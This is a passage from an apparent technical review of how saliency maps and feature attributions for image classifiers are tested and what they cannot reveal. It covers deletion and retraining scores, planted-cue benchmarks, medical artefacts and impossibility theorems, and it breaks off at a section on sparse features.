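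ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and the BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised the shape share in the cue-conflict test, made little or no difference. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%, while one trained to match pictures with text scored 77.8%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. Even in ResNet-50's last layers, two pictures made from the same pieces had more similar activations than two different pictures of the same animal.

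This is the best evidence here that ResNet-50 represents arrangement poorly, though it scored well above the BagNets. But the pieces are arbitrary squares in generated paintings, and Doshi and colleagues say the test doesn't directly examine how objects are composed of parts. ResNet-50 could have failed because it didn't recognise the painted parts.

Blacking out a part shows that its pixels matter, but not whether its position does. The car unit in InceptionV1 does depend on position, but it is a single unit. An experiment to separate detection from arrangement would need photographs with outlined parts, and two alterations that keep texture and colour as constant as possible. One would move whole parts to new places, with a control in which researchers cut the parts out and paste them back where they were. The other would leave the parts in place but break up their contours, with a control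 that breaks the same amount of contour elsewhere on the object. Some categories would have to share the same parts and differ only in arrangement. The researchers would also have to record the part units along with the class score, because different kinds of network would give different results:

| What the network does | Whole parts moved | Parts broken up in place |
|---|---|---|
| Sums the responses of part detectors | Score stays about the same | Part units and score both fall |
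| Represents how parts fit together | Score falls while the part units stay active | Part units and score both fall |
| Sums contour fragments without detecting parts | Score stays about the same | Score falls about as much as in the control |

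## 2019–2026: testing saliency maps against known answers

A saliency map can pass the randomisation tests and still mark the wrong pixels. To check a map, researchers need independent evidence of what the network relied on. Most have removed the pixels a map ranks highest and measured the effect. Others have planted a cue in the training photographs, so they knew beforehand what a correct map should mark.

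### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the removal test its usual form. To compute a deletion score, a program sets the pixels of a photograph to a constant value, starting with those of highest attribution, and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after each quarter of the pixels, the area is 0.31. If a worse map gave 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the area would be 0.66.

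An insertion score works in reverse. The program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels, highest attribution first, so a higher score is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used both scores to test their method, RISE. It covers the photograph with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average probability over the masks that left it visible. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was 0.727, compared with 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

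These scores don't depend on people judging where the evidence should be, so marking the road can raise a map's score if the network recognises a car partly from the road.

The main defect of blanking is that the probability may fall only because a half-blanked photograph looks strange to the network, a problem that led Sundararajan and colleagues to prefer axioms. Blanking can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that an oval region restored on a plain canvas might look like a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred copy.

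Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Lost information can therefore explain at most about 13 points of the 76-point drop, and the rest came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

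According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion, at least when insertion starts from a black image. The paper argues for deletion over insertion because deletion's early steps stay close to the original photograph.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied a check from psychological testing to removal scores. If a removal score measures how faithful a method is, it should rank the methods in much the same order from one photograph to the next. They measured this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the order never changes and 0 when it is random. They tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on a network for small photographs, and found the scores unreliable for individual maps. The results also depended on details such as whether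 removed pixels were replaced with the average colour or random colours, and different scores did not seem to measure the same thing.

Deletion and insertion are still standard tests. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for the small set of image regions that best preserves the network's output, and report insertion and deletion results. In one example, with a model that answers questions about pictures, the search raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. The method should score well because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the tests measure, so a high score is weaker evidence for it than for a method designed without the tests in mind.

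### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the strangeness of blanked pictures by training new networks on them. Their test, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test photograph with the original network.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each photograph with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs.
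4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs. The lower the accuracy, the better the map is supposed to be.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" (2019) first tested retraining after feature removal on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. Features were removed in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad order look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

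They then used ResNet-50 on three image collections: ImageNet, one of bird species and one of food dishes. For each method and level of removal, they trained five networks and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
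| Edge filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did less damage to accuracy than removing random pixels. The gap was smaller when fewer pixels were removed, and at 10% removal, guided backpropagation's choices did slightly more damage than random ones (58.5% accuracy against 60.1% for birds). Applying ordinary SmoothGrad to gradients or integrated gradients gave worse results than using a single map.

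The poor results came partly from ranking pixels by signed value, which treated a pixel with a strongly negative gradient as one of the least important. When Hooker and colleagues squared the maps before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random.

Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than everything else. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's gradient is 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four copies, ordinary SmoothGrad gives it 0, but both variants give it 9. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture. They left explaining this difference to future work.

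Grad-CAM was not in their comparison, but it did well in two later tests on small photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that integrated gradients did poorly in its test, even though the method satisfies completeness. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation had been removed.

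### The objection that the retrained network is a different one

A retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose every car photograph shows both a wheel and a badge, and the original network relies only on the badge. A faithful map highlights the badge. When researchers delete the badges and retrain, the new network learns to use wheels and loses no accuracy, so the map scores poorly on the test even though it correctly showed what the original network used.

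Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluated network is not the one that produced the maps. They argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence, because the removed pixels were then very probably informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the remaining pixels may contain the same information. In that case, testing several levels of removal should show a sudden drop once all the pixels containing that information are gone. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, says remove-and-retrain tests whether a method finds the key features of a dataset more than it tests how the method explains a particular network.

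A fall in accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compared deleting random single pixels with deleting one random rectangle. Neither method uses any information about the network. With 90% of each bird photograph removed, retrained networks were 62.0% accurate when single pixels were deleted and 5.3% accurate when a rectangle was deleted. With half removed, the figures were 71.0% and 28.2%. Unlike a large rectangle, scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that show roughly what is missing.

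The rectangle is therefore a fairer control than random pixels for any map that marks solid patches. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lowered accuracy on ImageNet to about 11%, compared with 63.5% for random pixels. The gap might be much smaller if they were compared with a random rectangle, but the two experiments used different photographs, so we can't tell from their figures.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring uses no information about the photograph or the network, so it can't add any about what the network did. They tried two kinds of smoothing on nine maps, three datasets and three levels of removal. The retrained network was less accurate with the blurred maps, which counts as an improvement, in 74 of 81 comparisons for the first kind and 76 of 81 for the second. Results were inconclusive only for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth.

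They also proved that a map can improve its score while losing all its information about the network. For example, images might have two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, with the label equal to the first pixel. Half of the maps mark the first pixel and half the second, depending on the network. If we delete the marked pixel, the best possible guesser is still right 75% of the time. If every map marks the first pixel instead, the guesser's accuracy drops to 50%, which counts as a better score, even though the map is now the same for every network.

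### Trivial maps that score well

Domeniconi and colleagues tested some popular measures of saliency map quality using maps that clearly explain nothing. One map had the value 0.5 at every pixel except a single 0 and a single 1. It scored about as well as real methods on two measures, Average Drop and ADCC, across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks.

Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how far the class probability falls, with a smaller fall being better. A map with the value 0.5 everywhere only darkens the photograph, which remains easy to recognise. ADCC was meant to prevent such tricks by combining Average Drop with two other measures. One penalises maps that cover too much, and the other rewards maps that stay the same when recomputed on the masked photograph. If the uniform map has a drop of 0.1, a coverage of 0.5 and an identical recomputed map,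 its ADCC score is the harmonic mean of 0.9, 0.5 and 1, which is 0.73 out of 1.

A measure called ROAD gave the trivial maps low scores. It fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings and compares removing the most relevant pixels first with removing the least relevant first. A map with nearly equal values everywhere barely ranks the pixels, so both removal orders have similar effects and the score is close to zero. But ROAD also favors blurred maps. Song and colleagues' smoothing improved ROAD scores in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons. Domeniconi and colleagues did not test deletion or insertion scores, so their result doesn't show that a flat map would do well on those.

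Phang, Park and Geras (2020) reported an earlier case of the same kind in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. They trained networks to produce masks and scored the masks with a measure that rewards a small box in which the class is still recognisable. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and on the development photographs a fixed box covering the central half of every picture scored better than all the trained masks.

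### Pasted objects and planted backgrounds

A test with a planted cue avoids removing anything. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut out objects of 10 kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into 10 kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures for each pairing. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked what each relied on:

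| Network | Object in scene | Scene only | Object on grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Trained on scenes | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%, so each network made almost no use of the other's cue. A good map of a bedroom with a dog in it should therefore be bright on the dog for the first network and much dimmer there for the second. For the scene network, the dog should also get a lower attribution than the piece of bedroom it covers. In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted a pasted dog until it hardly changed the network's logits, then checked whether it also hardly changed the map.

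Some saliency methods were more likely than others to highlight things that didn't matter to the network, and their ranking differed across the three tests. Highlighting a dog that doesn't affect the network's output is an especially harmful mistake, because people readily believe that a dog matters.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately trained a small convolutional network with a fault. The network learned to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird was on a sky background and every dog was in a bamboo forest. It was then 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds.

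The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked all of the background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods had a similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, while random noise scored practically zero. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had been the clear winners in remove-and-retrain, scored 0.06 and 0.08. When the researchers weighted the ideal map by each method's own attribution for the empty background, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest at 0.98.

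The two references differ because the researchers knew which region mattered but not which pixels in it. A network might recognise bamboo from a few stalks, in which case an evenly bright background would be wrong. The second reference accounts for this possibility, but it is easier to match because it is partly built from the method's own output.

Guided backpropagation scored 0.58 against the ideal map, close to most other methods, although it had failed an earlier test in which researchers randomised the network's last layer. Every picture had one learned background, so a map could mark the background without separating classes.

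The same methods were much worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues reversed the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared the maps of mislabelled pictures with maps of the same pictures from a network trained on the correct labels. The animal is in the same place under either label, and the SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a person looking for labelling errors would see almost nothing unusual.

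### Datasets where only one cue can work

In most planted tests, the original evidence is still in the picture, so a network might use both that and the planted evidence. To rule this out, Yilun Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, altered the labels as well as the pictures. If researchers assign two labels by tossing a coin, nothing in the original photographs can predict them, and a network's expected accuracy on new pictures is no more than 50%. If they then add a mark to the photographs with one of the labels, a network that reaches 95% must be using the mark. Zhou and colleagues found several deficiencies in saliency maps tested this way, and in two kinds of explanation for text.

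In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Harshay Shah and colleagues (2021) tested gradient maps on pictures made of two stacked blocks, a handwritten digit that determined the label and a pattern that carried no information. When the digit was on top in some pictures and below in others, the maps of ordinary trained networks highlighted both blocks, a failure the researchers called feature leakage. When the digit was always in the same position, the maps highlighted only the digit's block.

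A linear example shows how leakage arises. The digit can appear in either block, so the network has to detect it in both. Its score might be w · (top block) + w · (bottom block), with the same weights w for both blocks. The gradient is then w in both blocks, wherever the digit is. If the digit were always in the top block, the network would not need any weight on the bottom block.

The gradient in this example correctly measures sensitivity, because drawing a digit in the empty block would change the score. People are mistaken only when they take it to show what the network used in this picture. Ordinary photographs are like the shifting digits, since a wheel can appear almost anywhere in the frame.

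### The photographer's tag

The best-known success for saliency maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), in which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier trained on PASCAL photographs. LRP maps for many of its horse pictures were bright in the lower left corner, where a line of text named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse.

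The map suggested where to look, but the case is convincing because the edits showed that the tag affected the answer. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older design based on image statistics, rather than a convolutional network. The case shows that a map can expose an unsuspected cue, but not how often that happens with convolutional networks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also wanted to find such cues without checking every map. They computed a map for every picture of a class, shrank the maps to a common coarse size, and grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm, so a person had to look at only a few examples from each group. For horses, the groups included maps marking a horse and rider, maps marking the tag, and maps marking hurdles and other surroundings.

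Clustering saliency maps matters most when a cue is rare. If a fifth of the pictures have a tag, someone who looks at ten random maps has an 89% chance of seeing at least one from a tagged picture. If only 1 in 200 has a tag, the chance is 5%. But maps of the same cue are similar only if the cue stays in roughly the same place. A tag is always in a corner, whereas a plaster on a patient's skin could be anywhere.

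### Finding artefacts in medical images

In photographs used to detect skin cancer, plasters appear mostly beside harmless moles, so a network can learn that a plaster means no cancer. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) looked for cues like this in skin photographs, pictures of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and recordings of heartbeats. Some of the cues were already in the data, and the researchers planted others. They report finding and reducing reliance on these cues in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and transformers.

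They first look for pictures with unusual explanations, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, or for unusual features inside the network. Comparing explanations at a hidden layer instead of pixel by pixel helps with cues whose position varies from picture to picture. People with medical knowledge then decide whether an unusual group reflects a real sign of disease or an accident of how the data were collected.

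Once they have some examples of a cue, the researchers compute a direction in the layer's activations that represents it, and score every other picture along that direction. People check the highest-scoring pictures, correct the labels and compute the direction again. LRP can then map the pixels that contributed to a picture's score. In the researchers' examples, these maps outlined plasters, rulers and pacemakers. This is a narrower use of the maps than usual, because they only have to locate a cue that people have already identified.

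### Chest X-rays and radiologists

Doctors would also like to use saliency maps to see where a network found signs of disease. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Adriel Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions and devices visible on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined the same X-rays to show how well people could do. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven located the findings significantly less well than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

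Some of that gap comes from the maps' low resolution. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each value in a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map covers a 32 × 32 pixel square. If a 16 × 16 pixel finding lies inside one square, even a map that marks only that square has an IoU of 256/1,024, or 0.25.

The comparison can't show whether the remaining error comes from the map or the network. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network could learn to look for the cross, and a faithful map would then mark the cross and fail the comparison with radiologists. The study is strong evidence that doctors shouldn't use these maps to locate disease, but only indirect evidence about whether the maps are faithful.

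### Suspected cues and unsuspected ones

The sky and bamboo backgrounds were an easy case in one respect, because the researchers knew what they had planted. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up to those tests, argues that identifying an unknown cue is harder than confirming one that people already suspect. Its experiments trained networks to rely on planted cues, then tested whether explanations would reveal the cues to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. Attribution maps also appeared to show dependence on a cue that the network had not learned.

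The false alarms matter because a bright patch on a hospital's mark looks the same whether or not the network uses the mark. A person who already suspects the mark can test it by erasing it from some pictures, adding it to others and checking whether the network's answers change. Without that suspicion, they have to choose which of the many bright patches to test, and most people never run the test. In the earlier study of backgrounds, participants hesitated to reject the faulty network even though its maps highlighted the wrong region.

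A cue can also have no specific location in the picture. Pahde and colleagues distinguish objects, such as plasters and rulers, from slight shifts in colour or brightness caused by different scanners. Suppose a network's score is the average brightness of a picture with 10,000 pixels. The gradient is 1/10,000 at every pixel, so the map is uniformly grey. That map is faithful, but nobody could tell from it that the network was measuring brightness. With gradient times input, the brightest objects would stand out, and a reader might conclude that the network was detecting them.

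A direction in a layer's activations can still represent a shift like this and rank the pictures by how strongly they show it, because the cue doesn't have to be in any particular place. People then have to compare pictures from the two ends of the ranking to work out what differs.

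## 2021–2026: proofs of what an attribution cannot tell

Planted cues can show that a saliency map failed in a particular case, but not whether a better method would have succeeded. From 2020 onwards, several groups instead proved mathematically that even a correctly computed attribution leaves some questions about a network unanswered.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The simplest proof concerns the logit, the usual starting point for a gradient map. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged, even if the amount varies from picture to picture.

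Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ for a wheel and x₂ for the sky, and two classes, car and cat. A second network adds 5x₂ to both logits. For a picture in which both inputs are 1, the results are:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Car logit | 3x₁ = 3 | 3x₁ + 5x₂ = 8 |
| Cat logit | x₁ = 1 | x₁ + 5x₂ = 6 |
| Probability of car | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the car logit | (3, 0) | (3, 5) |
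| Gradient of the car logit minus the cat logit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of the probability of car | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every picture, but the second network's logit map is brightest on the sky, which has no effect on the choice between car and cat. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also give (3, 0) and (3, 5). Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the axiom covers only networks with the same output, and here the output is the logit, which differs between the two networks.

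Attributing the probability or the difference between two logits removes the shared term, but both have drawbacks. When a network is very confident, its probability barely changes with the input. If the car logit leads by 10, the gradient of the probability is only about 0.00005 times the gradient of the logit difference. The logit difference is still usable in this case, but with 1,000 classes someone has to choose which classes to compare. The evidence for a car rather than a cat may lie in different pixels from the evidence for a car rather than a bus.

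Neither repair makes the gradient reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also considered adding a tiny, rapid ripple to a network's loss, the error measure that training reduces. A ripple of 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically but have very different gradients.

The shared term affects removal tests too. In the second network, blacking out the sky lowers the car logit from 8 to 3 without changing the car probability. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that these tests measure probability or accuracy.

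Ordinary training puts no direct constraint on the shared term, so it is puzzling that real gradient maps show recognisable objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the logits also form a rough model of what each class looks like. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on small photographs to strengthen or weaken this implicit model. Gradient maps from the strengthened network identified the pixels unimportant to an ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A map can therefore do well on a removal test even when it comes from a different network. The improvement may come from smoother gradients rather than a stronger implicit model, because a simple penalty on large gradients also improved the maps.

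### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, can make attributions less reliable than plain gradients for questions about how the output responds to small changes in the picture. The requirement was meant to make attributions more reliable than gradients.

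Two curves show why. Let t be the brightness of one pixel, with 0 as the baseline and 1 as its value in the picture, and let two networks compute

f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t²

Both outputs go from 0 to 1 between t = 0 and t = 1, so a complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in both networks. But g peaks at t = 0.75, so brightening the pixel from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. Increasing the output means brightening the pixel for f and darkening it for g, and the attribution doesn't show this difference. The plain gradient does, since it is 1 for f and −1 for g.

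The general theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest. A black baseline usually does.
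- The possible networks include ones that behave in the specified way near the picture and follow a few straight segments elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour of the network near the picture. In the earlier saturation example, the input has an attribution of 1, although small changes to it have no effect. The curve 4t² − 4t has an attribution of 0, although its slope at t = 1 is 4. So the network may be highly sensitive to a pixel that is dark on the map.

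Bilodeau and colleagues applied the theorem to two common tasks. The first is finding out whether to raise or lower an input to get a better result, such as approval for a loan. The second is finding out whether the output responds at all to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem also extends to groups of inputs, so it covers all the pixels in a wheel as well as a single pixel.

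### What "no better than random guessing" means

The phrase has a precise meaning. Suppose someone has to say whether the output is rising or falling from the attribution alone. Their rule has a worst-case success rate on rising networks and another on falling ones. A weighted coin that comes up "rising" 70% of the time is right for 70% of rising networks and 30% of falling ones, so its two rates add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a total above 1. For example, the curves f and g both have an attribution of 1, so any rule has to treat them alike.

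The theorem limits what attributions can guarantee. Training may seldom produce networks like g, so the theorem doesn't imply that half of all attributions are wrong. A 2026 preprint on correlated features wrongly describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients satisfies both.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, clothes and CIFAR-10, with ten networks per dataset, each from a different random starting point. They varied 10 pixels in each of 20 pictures, one at a time, by up to 10% of the pixel's range, and compared the effect on the output with the pixel's attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both tasks.

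The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were also close to random guessing on pictures, although the theorem doesn't cover them, so the poor results can't be due to completeness and linearity alone. One pixel has very little influence on a picture's score, so the test is severe and shows little about whether a map can identify a region as large as a wheel. The local methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of data, such as chemical measurements of wines. Bilodeau and colleagues suggested that networks for tables may be simple enough for a gradient to describe them over a wider range.

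### What remains possible

The theorem leaves open whether methods that are not both complete and linear, such as the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, can do better. The plain gradient gives the effect of a small enough change to the input, but how small depends on the network and can't be determined from the gradient alone.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalized this difficulty in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They imagined someone who knows only that a network belongs to some large set of functions. This person learns the network's output for one input and rules out every function that gives a different one, then does the same with the explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step leaves a less complex set, as measured by how well its functions could fit random labels. If the original set contains all differentiable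 functions, a gradient is not informative. The earlier toy networks x × y and (x² + y²)/2 give some idea why, since they have the same output and gradient at one point but behave differently elsewhere.

A gradient is more informative when the function is known to be smooth. If the slope at an input is 2 and the second derivative never exceeds 1 in size, raising the input by 0.5 raises the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients become informative for functions with small gradients and little curvature, or when the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. Their analysis is for tabular data, and they leave its consequences for images to later work.

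Bilodeau and colleagues proposed the more direct remedy of defining the question and running the network repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether a watermark matters, we can change its pixels in many random ways and watch the output. This works if we know a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, ten pixels vary by 5%, and we want to detect any effect larger than 1% of the output. With about 20,000 runs, we find such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

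Nobody could test every possible change to a wheel this way, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. But we need only two runs, one with the photographer's tag and one without, to learn whether erasing it changes the answer for a horse picture. The result applies only to that edit to that picture, and a broader claim would require more pictures and other edits.

### Ranking features that occur together

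People often want to know which feature matters most, and to get the same answer if someone trains the network again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, argued that this is impossible when features are strongly correlated. They wanted a ranking to have three properties:

- Faithful: if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
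- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a score.

Their key assumption is that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. If every car photograph shows both a wheel and a badge, as in the earlier example, one network might rely mainly on wheels and another on badges. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say the wheel. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the wheel first for both networks, which is unfaithful to the network that relies on badges.

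The proof is four lines long, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The deduction is therefore valid, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The result also concerns a single ranking for many models, so it gives no reason to doubt a faithful ranking for one particular network.

The evidence that the assumption holds in practice comes from tabular data. In a collection of tumour measurements, perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers trained 50 decision-tree models with different random seeds, the order of these two features by SHAP value differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Some of the instability came from testing the models on different patients. With a fixed test set, the share of all feature pairs with unstable rankings dropped from 37% to 23%.

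Caraker and colleagues argue that opposite rankings are unavoidable when swapping two of a model's inputs gives another model in the same class. Fully connected networks meet this condition. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so they generally can't reproduce the effect of swapping two arbitrary pixels, and the assumption needs separate testing for images. Retrained networks might still differ in how much they rely on wheels and badges, but the preprint has no image experiments that would show this.

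The researchers' solution is to average attributions over many models and accept ties. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, rather than what one network does. They recommend using at least 25 models, but averages over that many still disagreed about the order 30% of the time for the tumour measurements. The rate fell to zero for averages over 50 models, but this may mean little because the researchers had only 50 to draw from.

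### Different methods for different questions

A more constructive view is that attributions often fail because nobody has said what they should measure. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods all replace the network with a linear function that best matches it over some set of altered inputs. The methods differ in which inputs they use and in whether they match the network's outputs or its gradients.

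For the curve g(t) = 3t − 2t², these choices lead to opposite attributions at t = 1:

| Method | Altered inputs | What it matches | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Copies with vanishingly small noise | Gradient | −1 |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with moderate noise | Gradient | −1 |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise | Copies with moderate noise | Output | −1 |
| Gradient times input | Copies scaled very slightly towards zero | Gradient | −1 |
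| Integrated gradients | Copies scaled by every amount from zero to full | Gradient | 1 |
| Covering one input at a time | Copies with one input set to zero | Output | 1 |
| LIME | Copies with combinations of inputs set to zero | Output | 1 |
| SHAP | The same combinations, with different weights | Output | 1 |

The first four rows describe the curve close to t = 1, where it falls. The other four compare t = 1 with t = 0 in some way, and the curve rises by 1 overall between t = 0 and t = 1. Both answers are correct, but taking either one as "the importance of the pixel" could mislead a reader.

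Han and colleagues also proved that no single explanation can be accurate for every set of alterations unless the network is as simple as the function replacing it. For g, the line with slope −1 through the point at t = 1 gives 2 at t = 0, where the true output is 0. The line with slope 1 through the same point gives 1.1 at t = 1.1, where the true output is 0.88.

Removal tests, including deletion scores, therefore favour attribution methods that resemble the way the test alters the features. Han and colleagues altered the least important features in two ways for a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. When they set the features to zero, the methods that compare with zero did best, along with gradient times input. When they added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

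Han and colleagues suggest a minimum test for choosing between methods: if the network is linear, the explanation should recover its weights. The gradient passes, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero fails because it multiplies each weight by its input. Someone who wants to know what each input contributed to the score needs those products, so the test favours methods that show how the score changes with each input over methods that show each input's contribution. The framework also leaves out Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, so it can't be used to determine what a Grad-CAM map approximates.

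Some of the confusion is visible in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This 2026 taxonomy traces many disagreements and failures to five choices that users rarely see:

- the value function, which defines what it means for an input to be absent
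- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the reference to the picture
- the perturbation distribution, which determines which altered pictures count as nearby
- the conservation rule, which determines how a backward pass divides a quantity among units

The first choice can decide whether a wheel matters at all. If we paint the wheel grey, the car score may drop sharply, which shows how the network responds to an odd picture with a grey patch. If we instead fill the gap with whatever usually appears there, given the rest of the car, we will probably paint in another wheel, and the score will hardly change. This second result shows how much the wheel adds to what the rest of the car already reveals.

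The taxonomy includes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Reporting them would show readers which question an attribution addresses and would explain many apparent contradictions. It wouldn't remove the limits that the theorems establish. Even if a study fully reports its black baseline and straight path, f and g will still have the same attribution. Full reporting also doesn't protect against tampering. Researchers have deliberately altered both saliency maps and pictures of what units respond to while barely changing the networks' predictions.

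## 2022–2026: from single units to sparse features

Two networks can have identical attributions even though their units respond to different things, so researchers still have to examine a layer directly to learn what it represents. Single units are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Since 2022, much of the work has moved from single units to directions in a layer's activation space, and to a tool that finds these directions without labelled examples.

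### Three features in two units

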